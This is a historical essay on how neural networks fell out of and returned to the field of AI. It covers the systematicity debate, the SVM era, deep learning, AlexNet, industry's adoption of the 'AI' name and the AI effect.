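In 1990 Rappa and Debackere surveyed 700 neural network researchers in thirty countries. About 34 per cent had come from electrical engineering, 19 per cent from physical science and 18 per cent from computer science, but only 5 per cent from psychology and cognitive science. Psychologists had written the book that made the revival famous, but most of the researchers came from engineering and physical science, and few of them had any reason to care whether AI departments approved of their work.

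AI became slightly more open to neural networks, and the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its first workshop on them at its annual meeting in July 1987. But the AI boom was ending. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its low point around 1999. Neural network research was growing, so a researcher in that field would have gained little by moving to AI in 1988.

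DARPA began its neural network study in October 1987, with Widrow as director. The study led to a proposal for an eight-year programme costing $390 million, or about $49 million a year. *EE Times*, a trade newspaper, put the agency's spending on AI over the previous ten years at $500 million, so the proposal would have funded networks at about the same annual rate as AI. Jasper Lupo, who sponsored the study, told the 1988 conference that the technology was more important than the atom bomb.

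DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, about $14 million a year. Its deputy director for research, Craig Fields, admitted that even this was a gamble, because no theory showed that the success of small networks on small problems would carry over to large networks on large problems. One of the programme's three aims was to compare networks with established methods, including symbolic AI, on tasks such as recognising military targets and continuous speech. DARPA, which had funded most of American AI, was therefore treating neural networks as a competitor to AI.

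### Could a network be a theory of mind?

The PDP group's larger claim, about minds, drew the most serious reply. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that networks could not explain how people think. They accepted that networks could learn and could compute almost any function, but they objected to the way networks represent things.

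1. People's grasp of language is systematic. Nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book could easily be in that position, because learning one phrase teaches nothing about another.
2. Thought is systematic too. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
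3. The natural explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order, and that the mind works on the parts according to their order. This is what it means to process symbols.
4. In a network, one node can stand for the first thought and another for the second. (A node here is a unit or a group of units.) The connections to each are independent, so a network could have the first thought without being able to have the second.
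5. Somebody could wire up a network so that it did combine parts in the right way. But then it would be running a symbolic system, as the transistors in an ordinary computer do.

Brian McLaughlin, a philosopher who worked with Fodor, later stated this as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux*. If networks cannot explain why thought is systematic, they fail as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing symbols, they are not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

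Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the point applied to animals as well as to language. If animal minds were like networks with gaps, some animals should be able to learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger. They were prepared to bet that such animals are rare. They also rejected the argument that the brain's structure favors neural networks, because the VAX, a popular computer of the time, was physically a network of elements that switch on at a threshold, yet it processed symbols.

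The fourth step is the weakest. It shows that a network need not be systematic, but the same is true of symbolic programs. A programmer could store "John loves the girl" as an indivisible symbol and never provide for "the girl loves John". To explain why people are always systematic, a symbolic theorist has to assume that the mind builds its thoughts from reusable parts and applies the same rules to all of them. If that assumption is allowed, a network theorist may ask for a similar one. Fodor and Pylyshyn were still right to demand an explanation, and in 1988 network theorists did not have a good one.

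Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed that networks avoid structured representations, when many researchers were building networks that had them. They also argued that the symbolic approach has trouble with everyday reasoning. Someone who sees Fred walk past the window at nine every morning can infer that he is going to buy a newspaper. But the inference fails if it is Christmas Day, if somebody is mugging Fred or if he is already reading *The Times*, and nobody can write down all the exceptions in advance.

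### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a member of the PDP group, accepted that thoughts have parts but denied that the parts have to be symbols. In his example, a network represents a cup with coffee by a pattern of active units for features such as an upright container, a handle, a hot brown liquid and a smell of roasting. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup leaves the pattern for coffee in a cup. Subtracting the pattern for an empty tin from the pattern for a tin of coffee would instead leave features of something dry and powdery. The part of the thought that corresponds to coffee therefore changes with its surroundings, whereas a symbol stays the same wherever it occurs.

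This did not answer the question about John and the girl. Smolensky had a more exact method for that, the tensor product. Each person and each role, the one who loves and the one who is loved, gets a code of several numbers. The network multiplies every number in the person's code by every number in the role's code and puts each result on its own unit. Then it adds up each unit's results for all the people in the sentence.

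In a very small version, the code for John is (1, 1) and the code for the girl is (1, −1). The code for the lover is also (1, 1), and the code for the loved one is also (1, −1). This version requires four units.

| Unit | John as lover | Girl as loved | "John loves the girl" | Girl as lover | John as loved | "The girl loves John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | **2** | 1 | 1 | **2** |
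| 2 | 1 | −1 | **0** | 1 | −1 | **0** |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | **0** | −1 | 1 | **0** |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | **2** | −1 | −1 | **−2** |

The network identifies the lover by adding the values of units 1 and 2, then those of units 3 and 4. For the first sentence this gives 2 and 2, which is twice John's code. For the second it gives 2 and −2, which is twice the girl's. No single unit stands for John, yet any network that builds the first thought this way can also build the second. But the method needs many units. If the codes for people and roles each had a hundred numbers, the network would need 10,000 units, and sentences inside sentences would multiply that number again.

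Smolensky published the method in 1990 in *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's leading journal, in an issue on networks that process symbols. So by then part of the argument was taking place inside AI.

Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, maintained that Smolensky's solution still did not work, for a reason he and McLaughlin had given in 1990. When somebody writes "John loves the girl", the word "John" is physically on the page and can have effects of its own. In Smolensky's network only the sums exist, and an observer can calculate John from them. Fodor argued that a part that isn't there cannot cause anything, so it cannot explain how a person thinks. The objection seems too strict, because later units in a network can do the same calculation as the observer, and what they do next then depends on whether John was the lover or the loved one.

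The dispute never ended. MIT Press published a whole volume that reconsidered the challenge, *The architecture of cognition* (2014).

### What later networks can do

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported the most direct test so far in *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, published in *Nature*. They used small invented languages. A learner might see that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green circle and "dax fep" three red circles, and then have to work out "wif fep". People gave the systematic answer about four times out of five. Lake and Baroni trained a network of a standard modern design on a long series of such puzzles, and kept changing the words' meanings so that the network could do well only by learning how to combine parts. It then did about as well as people on new puzzles and made similar mistakes.

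The result disproves the strong claim that an ordinary network cannot be systematic unless a designer builds symbols into it. It does not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's actual argument that nothing about networks guarantees systematicity. Lake and Baroni's network became systematic because of how they trained it, and on other benchmarks the same approach failed completely when the test required longer answers or sentence structures the network had not seen. A defender of Fodor could also say that the training had produced a symbolic system inside the network. It is hard to see what experiment would decide that unless the two sides first agree on what counts as a symbol.

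A second finding from 2023 showed a gap in language models' memory rather than their understanding, so it does not support Fodor and Pylyshyn, though it may at first appear to. *The Reversal Curse*, by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, showed that models which learn a fact in one direction often cannot recall it in the other. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. When the fact is in the prompt, a model can usually reverse it. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about which thoughts a mind can have, and today's language models handle "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" equally well.

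So the philosophical question remains open in a narrower form. It matters much less to engineers than it once did, because networks now do in practice what the argument suggested they would do only by luck or by imitating symbols.

### One AI or many?

Two essays in a 1988 issue of the journal *Daedalus* discussed what the revival meant for AI as a field. One was *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, AI's best-known critic for two decades, and his brother Stuart, an engineer. They described two research programmes that had competed since the 1950s. One used the computer to manipulate symbols standing for the world and took problem solving as its model of intelligence. The other used the computer to model the brain and took learning as its model of intelligence. The Dreyfuses thought that the symbolic programme had won around 1970 partly because of money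 and a long philosophical tradition of explaining things by rules, and that AI now faced the same choice again.

Fodor and Pylyshyn listed the Dreyfus brothers in what they called the "fan club" of connectionism, which was a little unfair. The Dreyfuses wanted networks to get the chance they had missed, but they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had human needs and a human body. In their essay, they treated networks as one of the two original ways of doing AI, at a time when many people in both camps still spoke of them as something other than AI.

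Papert, who wrote the other essay, thought both camps were making the same mistake. Newell believed that a single kind of rule-based program could express all knowledge, and the PDP group expected the same of networks of simple units. Papert called this a category error. He argued that a mechanism common to all thinking would not explain the differences between playing chess and falling in love, just as a theory of how life began does not explain why tigers have stripes. He did not expect either side to win in the end, and wanted AI to become a way of studying different kinds of knowing.

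He was also sceptical about the revival. The influential new networks ran on small computers, he wrote, and researchers could have built them "in 1970 with ease". He attributed the excitement to cultural changes, including a turn towards holistic ideas and the prestige of brain science. He was right that the demonstrations were small, but in calling them easy to build he overlooked the training method that Widrow's and Rosen's groups had needed and never found.

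Papert's forecast has not held up well, since neural networks now dominate AI and one general design handles text, images and sound. His point about explanation is harder to dismiss, because knowing that the same kind of network can play chess and write a love letter does not explain how it does either.

### Back in the textbooks

Ginsberg's 1993 textbook covered neural networks, as few earlier textbooks had, but rejected them. He complained that they contained no explicit statements of their knowledge. This was similar to Fodor and Pylyshyn's worry, though Ginsberg raised it as an engineer. All three wanted knowledge to come in separate pieces that a system could recombine.

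Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) soon became the standard undergraduate text around the world. According to Haigh, it gave neural networks one chapter out of 27, shared with belief networks, which are diagrams of probabilities unrelated to neurons. The chapter explained backpropagation properly but also listed drawbacks of neural networks, including that they could not express as much as logic and that their workings were opaque. Russell and Norvig concluded that simple networks without loops were very promising for learning to turn inputs into outputs, but did not, in their existing form, provide the comprehensive theory of learning that the field needed.

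That judgement is about learning and is milder than Rich's two sentences of 1983. It also fitted the book's general approach, which presented AI as the design of agents that act rationally under uncertainty and gave most attention to probability. In the late 1980s Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, worked out how to reason with probabilities on a large scale, and many researchers had come to doubt that hand-written rules were enough. Networks returned to a field that had loosened its definition of AI after the expert systems boom collapsed. In 1996 another textbook, by the philosopher Andy Clark, listed connectionism as one of three main approaches to AI, beside symbolic AI and artificial life (the simulation of living things).

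Publication data show that neural networks became popular, but not that they were accepted as AI. Cardon and colleagues compared the influence of papers on neural networks with that of papers on symbolic methods, and found that the network papers were clearly more influential from the mid-1990s. But they collected the network papers by searching for terms such as "artificial neural network" in every science that their database covers, so a chemist's paper that used a network to fit a curve would count.

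Haigh's memory of interviewing the AI group at Manchester University as a student in 1994 is a better guide to how things looked inside a department. The group's professor, David Brée, said that AI was mostly "thrashing around" but had perhaps three islands of success, the most recent being neural networks. Two of the group's seven members worked on them. Another, who had trained in philosophy, was so committed to logic that he thought AI should stand for "automated inference".

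## When did neural networks start to be called AI again?

Neural networks gradually came to be called AI again, mostly between about 2013 and 2018, and companies adopted the name before many researchers did. In 2007 the best-known neural network researchers said they hoped to build AI, but they called their work machine learning. By 2018 Cardon and colleagues described the name's return as "an interesting enigma", since it now referred mainly to a method that AI researchers had once pushed out of the field. For about twenty years before that, researchers had good reasons to avoid the name.

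### After the expert systems

The best-known expert system of the 1980s was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into working configurations of parts. Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC estimated that XCON and a related system saved it over $40 million a year. But people had to keep the rules up to date, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM that few other companies could afford anything similar. Customers who had bought software to replace scarce experts had to hire other experts to maintain it.

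IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) blames the crash on hardware instead, because expert systems needed specialised computers that could not compete with cheap desktop machines. The two accounts are compatible, since upkeep explains why customers lost interest in the software, and cheap desktops explain why the makers of specialised machines failed. The Pentagon was also losing patience, and at the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle project.

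Drew McDermott of Yale had described such a collapse in 1984, when the boom was still growing. In his worst case, every start-up fails, the large companies leave, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". He called this unlikely, but much of it happened. In the 1990s companies kept applying written rules to complicated processes, but called it business logic. Even during the boom, people had often said "expert systems" because it was less controversial than "artificial intelligence".

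Universities changed more slowly. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared, though grants became harder to get. Between 1995 and 2010, nobody won a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on AI.

The name "AI" was discredited, and neural network researchers had an extra reason to avoid it because it was associated with their old rivals. Symbolic AI still dominated groups such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and neural network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere. They presented their work as machine learning, and later as deep learning or big data. In 2011 Wooldridge, then chair of the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested, Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM.

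Whether work was called AI had always depended partly on who funded it. ARPA classed its speech recognition programme of the 1970s as AI, but IBM did not consider Jelinek's statistical work on the same problem to be AI. By 2011, though, IBM was presenting Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as artificial intelligence. Watson worked largely by finding passages that were statistically similar to the question. So at least one large company thought the name was worth using again a year before neural networks had their great success, but for a system that was not based on them.

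### Out of fashion in machine learning too

From about 1995, even many machine learning researchers preferred the support-vector machine (SVM), introduced in 1992, to neural networks.

An SVM keeps some of its training examples as templates. To classify a new picture, it measures how closely the picture resembles each template, multiplies each resemblance by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets only the weights. In slides for a talk, *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun (2007) compared this with the perceptron of 1957, which also had a fixed first layer and a trainable second one, though its first layer was much smaller.

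SVMs worked very well on small datasets, and training one was guaranteed to find the best solution because the problem is convex. This means that the error, plotted against the weights, forms a single bowl, so a procedure that keeps going downhill must end up at the lowest point. For a network with hidden layers, the plot has many valleys and flat stretches, so the same procedure may stop at a poor solution, and nobody could prove that it would not.

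In December 2006, David Corfield, a philosopher who worked with SVM researchers in Tübingen, wrote in *Back from NIPS 2006* (Corfield, 2006) that neural networks had seemed to have "had their day" until a new way of training deep ones revived interest. NIPS is now called NeurIPS.

Cardon and colleagues interviewed French researchers who remembered when neural networks were out of favor. A pioneer of deep learning said that reviewers' only objection was that networks were not convex. A computer vision researcher said that nobody could publish a paper on a neural network until 2010, and that when LeCun visited his laboratory, colleagues had to make an effort to eat with him. These are anonymous memories, told after neural networks had succeeded, and "nobody" is an exaggeration. The same researcher also said that only about five laboratories in the world could make the networks work. Others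 tried and failed, which is a more respectable reason for the neglect, since scientists are right to be wary of results they cannot reproduce.

LeCun knew of this complaint. One of his slides was headed "Only Yann can do it" followed by "(NOT!)", and pointed to a working network that Mike O'Neill had posted on a website for programmers. On convexity, he told his colleagues that they were suffering from an "acute convexivitis epidemic". He argued that the many valleys do little harm in a large network. Many of them are copies of each other, since two hidden units can swap all their weights without changing what the network computes. He conceded that training was unreliable when a network was only just big enough for its task, and his remedy was to make it much bigger than necessary.

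In LeCun's tests on photographs of objects against plain backgrounds, an SVM had an error rate of 11.6 per cent and a convolutional network 5.8 per cent. When the objects were off-centre and the backgrounds cluttered, the SVM's error rate rose to 43.3 per cent and the network's to only 7.8 per cent. Replacing the network's last layer with an SVM gave 5.9 per cent, so an SVM worked well as the last step once the earlier layers had extracted useful features. LeCun was advocating a kind of network he had developed himself, but the gap on cluttered images is too large to be explained by how he presented the results.

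### The case for depth

The name "deep learning" came out of an argument about why the template method would fail on hard tasks. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) called SVMs "shallow" because they have one layer of templates and one of weights, and contrasted them with "deep" networks, which have several trained layers. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, had worked with LeCun on the cheque reader at Bell Labs.

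They accepted that a large enough shallow machine can represent any function, but they objected to the size and the number of examples needed. Suppose an object can appear in ten positions, at ten angles and in ten kinds of light. A machine that compares whole pictures may need templates close to each of the 1,000 combinations. A machine with several layers can deal with simple features first and combine them later, so it does not have to be trained on every combination.

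LeCun's slides illustrate the saving with parity, the old test from *Perceptrons*. With 20 inputs, a tree of 19 exclusive-or gates can compute it, while a circuit with one layer of AND gates feeding a single OR gate needs 2¹⁹ (524,288) AND gates. The example is limited evidence about neural networks, because units that add their inputs and compare the sum with a threshold are more powerful than AND gates. One hidden layer of 20 such units is enough. Bengio and LeCun had better evidence in the performance of convolutional networks on images.

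In the same chapter, these researchers addressed "the Machine Learning community" but named AI as their aim in the title. They used "AI-set" for all the tasks an intelligent agent should be able to learn. They accused their colleagues of "defeatism" for designing a separate solution by hand for every task, and of "denial" for trusting a general-purpose SVM to learn any task. So five years before AlexNet, two leaders of the field already described AI as their goal, though they did not use it as the name of their discipline.

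### A Canadian institute and a new name

Cardon and colleagues write that the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio depended exclusively on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) for support. This can hardly be literally true, since all three held university posts, but the institute clearly mattered. At CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), held in Toronto in August, Hinton and Bengio taught alongside researchers on biological vision. The title of the institute's programme included neither "artificial intelligence" nor "neural networks". The speakers used such terms more freely, and Bengio (2007), in *Deep Architectures for Baby AI*, listed "Building AI" among his grand goals.

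By then the group had a new method. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way of preparing a deep network one layer at a time. LeCun's slides give the general recipe:

1. An encoder turns each picture into a list of features, and a decoder tries to rebuild the picture from the list. Training improves both until the copy is good. Nobody has to label the pictures, because the picture itself is the right answer.
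2. The features become the input for the next layer, which learns in the same way.
3. When every layer has had its turn, backpropagation adjusts the whole network using labelled examples.

Backpropagation then starts from weights that already suit the pictures instead of random ones. LeCun collected the error rates for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. None of the methods below used extra, artificially distorted digits.

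| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network with three layers | 1.53% |
| SVM | 1.40% |
| Ordinary network, prepared layer by layer | 0.95% |
| Convolutional network | 0.70% |
| Convolutional network, first layer prepared without labels | 0.60% |

The SVM's supporters were right that it beat an ordinary neural network, but the new method beat the SVM. The gap between their error rates, 1.40 and 0.95 per cent, amounted to 45 digits in a test of 10,000, and a sceptic could reasonably ask what that would mean for harder problems.

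Rina Dechter used the phrase "deep learning" in 1986 for a technique in symbolic problem solving. Cardon and colleagues credit Hinton with coining it in 2006, but it is safer to say that his group made it popular. The name was effective because it contrasted the approach with the "shallow" SVM and left out "neural network", which reviewers associated with failure.

The best-known episode of these years was a fringe meeting in December 2007. According to Cardon and colleagues, the group held it in response to NIPS rejecting its papers, and drove participants to a Hyatt hotel in Vancouver. The drive was probably short, because NIPS itself was at the Hyatt Regency there (*Twenty-First Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems*, 2007). Cardon and colleagues connect LeCun's talk on convexity with the fringe meeting, but his slides, dated 7 December, cite the "deep learning satellite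 session" as if it were a separate event.

Hinton also gave an official tutorial at the main conference, *Deep Belief Nets* (2007), on the new training method. The group was a minority, but other researchers listened to it, which put it in a better position than Rosenblatt's successors had in AI in the 1970s. Artificial intelligence was fairly marginal at the conference too. The organisers listed ten topics, one of which was "Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence".

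Rejections continued for some years. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that, at about the time they built AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference turned down a paper by LeCun's group. The reviewers rejected it because it used neural networks, which learn from examples, and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Russell and Norvig had similarly complained in 1995 that neural networks were opaque.

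### AlexNet

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph and was marked wrong only if none was correct. The AlexNet entry had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the second-best entry.

The winning figure is an average over several networks, which is worth taking apart.

| Entry | Errors |
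|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five similar networks | 16.4% |
| Those five plus two trained beforehand on 15 million images | 15.3% |
| Second-best team, also averaging several classifiers | 26.2% |

The extra images improved the result by only about one percentage point. A single network trained only on the contest's 1.2 million images still beat the runner-up by eight points. By one account, the other leading teams were less than one point apart.

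That account comes from the computer vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed, and his numbers are slightly off. He remembered 17 per cent for AlexNet and 100 million weights, where the paper has 15.3 per cent and 60 million. The 17 per cent is probably the network's result on the 2010 contest, which the paper also reports. (An early abstract of the AlexNet paper has 18.9 per cent for the same images, so several figures are in circulation.)

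He also described how the result was received at the conference in October 2012. Specialists in computer vision had refined descriptions of edges and corners for about ten years, and a student had more or less discarded that work. Li Fei-Fei, who had started ImageNet, asked LeCun whether these networks were really so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. By this account, LeCun replied that they were exactly the same.

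They were not quite the same, because AlexNet used units that train faster than the old S-shaped ones and a new technique to reduce memorising of the training data. But LeCun was right about the main design. AlexNet, deep learning's most famous success, also did not use the layer-by-layer pretraining that had revived interest in 2006 and made "deep learning" a popular name. Its designers left pretraining out to keep their experiments simple, though they still expected it to help.

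Krizhevsky and his colleagues write that computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two. According to IEEE Spectrum, almost every entry in the next year's contest used them. By 2015 the error rate had fallen by a further factor of three. In their epilogue, Krizhevsky and his colleagues give much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks and call Li Fei-Fei's labelled photographs "the essential missing ingredient".

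The paper that started all this describes its method as machine learning, and it never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

### The sign on the laboratory door

Companies began calling their neural network research "AI" around 2013. Facebook hired Yann LeCun that December to lead a new laboratory, Facebook AI Research. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened an Institute of Deep Learning in 2013 and added a Silicon Valley AI Lab in 2014. Microsoft put its research division into an "AI and Research Group" in 2016, and Google renamed Google Research "Google AI" in 2018.

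Researchers' conferences kept technical names for longer. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) was about deep learning and had no "AI" in its title, but its 2015 programme listed speakers from "Facebook AI Research".

By 2017 some people were choosing between the two terms according to the topic. In a blog post for its customers, the software company SAP (2017) suggested saying "artificial intelligence" when discussing what the technology will do for a business and "machine learning" when discussing how to build it. Although a vendor's blog is weak evidence of how most people used the terms, it is good evidence that a company using both to market its products thought they described the same products.

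Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, announced in 2019. In 2024 the Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Hinton, and half of the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for predicting the shapes of proteins with a neural network. Newspapers treated all of these as prizes for AI, but the official citations for the Turing Award and the physics prize do not include the words "artificial intelligence". The Turing citation is for making deep neural networks a critical part of computing, and the physics citation is about machine learning with artificial neural networks.

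### Why this name?

Haigh finds it strange that the computer industry, which normally invents new names to make old ideas exciting, attached an old name to a new technology after network researchers had spent years building up names of their own. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, he looks for the explanation outside universities. "Machine learning" sounds technical, whereas everybody knows artificial intelligence from films, novels and video games. He also credits a small group of founders and investors, including Hassabis, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whose predictions about superhuman machines would have been much less persuasive under the name "deep learning".

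This is part of Haigh's larger argument that AI is best understood as a brand. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020s lecture for the Institute for Human Sciences (IWM) in Vienna, he described it as a name attached to "a rotating cast of technologies". He is more cautious in the report on his *AI History Project*, where he says that there is very little technical continuity since the 1950s, but also that AI was a real subfield of computer science from the 1960s to the 1980s, with courses, journals and textbooks. A brand could not have kept neural networks out of the field without editors and teachers.

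Hinton's recollection that politicians, funders and industry wanted the name AI supports Haigh. But popular culture doesn't easily explain the timing. *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984, yet the name still became an embarrassment in the 1990s, so something else had to change before it could return.

Better performance is the obvious explanation, and it accounts for why money came back after 2012 and not in 2002, but it accounts less well for why people started using the word "AI" again. Machine learning programs had already been filtering spam and recommending products for years, and hardly anybody called them AI. IEEE Spectrum gives the performance explanation, crediting data and graphics chips for making the old method work, along with its successes in images, speech and games. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from a 2026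 book about the AI industry, concedes that people have abused the term in the past but argues that it now means much more than it used to.

The best explanation combines both causes. Good results made the name "AI" safe to use, and its fame outside the field made it attractive. Researchers' own ambitions were a third influence. Bengio and LeCun had said in 2007 that AI was their goal, and DeepMind's founders had announced the same ambition in 2010. When companies adopted the name, some of their researchers had long wanted it, though others, as Hinton's irritation shows, had not.

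In 2018 Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, remarked that Norbert Wiener's intellectual agenda had come to dominate "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology" (reprinted in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*). By Wiener's agenda he meant a view of intelligent systems tied to statistics, pattern recognition, information theory and control theory, whereas McCarthy emphasised logic. McCarthy had chosen the term "artificial intelligence" partly to get away from Wiener.

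The remark is mostly right as history. Training by correcting errors has its roots in control theory, and modern networks are statistical. But McCarthy also objected to analog feedback and insisted that the way forward was to program computers, and today's large networks are all programs running on digital machines. Jordan does not try to explain why the name caught on, and he expected the situation to be temporary because "the pendulum swings more in AI than in most fields". Artzi sympathises with Jordan's complaint about the term but notes that the world then went in a completely different direction.

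### What the counts can show

Several attempts to measure these changes seem to give conflicting results. Cardon and colleagues show neural networks ahead of symbolic AI from the mid-1990s, which is when the people they interviewed say the worst years began.

Their data came from a February 2018 search of Web of Science, a database of scientific publications. For the comparison over time they used two collections, which are different from the 27,656 papers behind their map of cited authors. One has 65,522 papers that match terms they chose for symbolic AI, such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "lisp". The other has 106,278 papers that match terms for neural networks, such as "perceptron", "artificial neural network" and "deep learning". According to their summary page, they counted the publications that each collection cites, adjusted the counts for the total size of the database,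 and plotted the ratio of one to the other.

The curve and the memories can both be right. The simplest reason is that neither list of search terms includes SVMs, so the graph could not show the success of the method that displaced neural networks at machine learning conferences. The ratio may also have risen because its denominator shrank, as interest in expert systems was collapsing in the mid-1990s. And the network collection includes papers by engineers and chemists who used a small network as a tool and never sent a paper to NIPS.

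The curve also reflects hindsight. It begins in 1935, long before anyone wrote a paper about expert systems, so it must place each cited work in the year it was published rather than the year it was cited. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design for networks with a long memory, which became very popular in the 2010s. Citations to it from 2016 therefore make neural networks look more prominent in 1997 than they were at the time.

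The search terms are rough too. "Lisp" can also mean a speech defect, "search tree" is a common term in ordinary programming, and a paper on town planning could match "planning" and "logic". The list omits plain "neural network", without "artificial" or "deep" in front of it. The title of DeepMind's 2016 paper on Go, "Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search", puts it in both collections. The curve still shows that neural networks were widely used and later proved influential, but it doesn't show whether they were respected at the time or whether anybody called them AI.

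Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts how often phrases occur in a large collection of books, gives a closer measure of how the name was used. Haigh used it in Communications of the ACM and found that "artificial intelligence" rose steadily in the 1970s and sharply in the 1980s. At the peak, "expert systems" was just as common. Both then fell, and by 2010 references to AI were at less than a third of their highest level and still falling. In the following decade "machine learning" rose steeply and overtook both "artificial intelligence" and "computer science". So the method first became famous as machine learning. The counts cover books in English, which take time to write, and they mix science fiction with textbooks.

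Conference attendance gives another date. Haigh reports that it had fully recovered by the early 2010s from a low point around 1999, with the AI community now spread over about a dozen specialised conferences instead of two general ones. But these included meetings on neural networks and computer vision, whose participants often did not say that they worked on AI. Leaving those meetings out makes the AI winter much longer, so the date of the recovery depends on whether neural networks are counted as AI in 2010.

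Later work avoided part of this problem by using papers that researchers had chosen to label as AI. In 2019 Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* analysed the abstracts of 16,625 papers in the AI section of a large preprint archive. Words such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule" had declined most, while "data", "network" and similar words had grown most. Machine learning displaced hand-written knowledge around the turn of the century, but neural networks took off only in the early 2010s. This timing matches what insiders remember, but the analysis still undercounts neural network research, since many network researchers filed their papers under machine learning.

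These series mainly cover the English-speaking world. Haigh notes that in South Korea, publications and funding for AI rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while Americans were hurrying to drop the name.

### Where symbolic AI stands now

Symbolic AI was not excluded from the field as neural networks had been in the 1970s. In the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, neural networks shared one of the 27 chapters. In the current edition, the fourth, published in 2020, two of the 28 chapters have "deep learning" in their titles, and networks appear in others, such as the one on computer vision. But five chapters still cover logic, the representation of knowledge and planning, and several more cover search. Students can therefore still learn about symbolic AI from this book, whereas readers of Winston's 1977 textbook would not have learned that neural networks existed.

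Outside the classroom, written rules are still widely used, though they are seldom called AI. Comparing the two eras, Haigh describes twentieth-century AI as rarely applied outside the laboratory, which seems harsh given his own remarks about business logic and network security. Cyc is also still in use. By his count it had grown to about 30 million rules, and a private company was still developing it and selling licences in 2024.

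Symbolic methods also survive inside systems that people think of as neural. DeepMind's Go program used neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves, and a tree search to look ahead, as chess programs had done for decades. IEEE Spectrum gives the example of a robot hand that OpenAI taught to solve a Rubik's cube. Neural networks recognised the cube and controlled the fingers, a conventional algorithm worked out which face to turn next, and people readily called the whole system AI.

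Research is less balanced than the textbook. Joel Klinger and colleagues found in 2020 that the range of topics in AI research had stopped widening, and that work involving companies covered a narrower range than work in universities. *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (Steels, Dooms and van Trijp, 2026) argues that the dominant approach now crowds out alternatives and leaves the field fragile. Luc Steels has worked on AI since before the expert systems boom, partly on methods that are now out of favour, so he has a stake in the argument, much as Hinton did in 1985. Symbolic researchers today struggle for funding, as Rosenblatt did, but their work is still called AI.

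## Why do people say that a working system is not really AI?

AI researchers have long complained that people count a task as AI only until a computer can do it. They call this the AI effect. It is not a general rule, because neural networks followed the opposite pattern. They lost the name "artificial intelligence" while they were failing and began to regain it after 2012, once they had started to work.

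Pamela McCorduck, whose *Machines Who Think* was one of the first histories of the field, wrote that every time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem, a chorus of critics answered "but that's not thinking". Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, takes this to mean that people deny a task needs intelligence only after a machine has done it.

Larry Tesler, a computer scientist best known for his work on user interfaces, made the most quoted remark on the subject in about 1970. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler writes in *CV*, a page on his website, that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His wording is about what people mean by intelligence, rather than which programs get called AI. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly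 unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

Rodney Brooks, the MIT robot builder, had a different explanation. "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical," he said, quoted in Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002). On this view, people stop calling a system AI once they understand how it works, whether or not it threatens their pride. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes a similar remark by Alan Turing from 1948, that "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine whose behaviour we can explain and predict.

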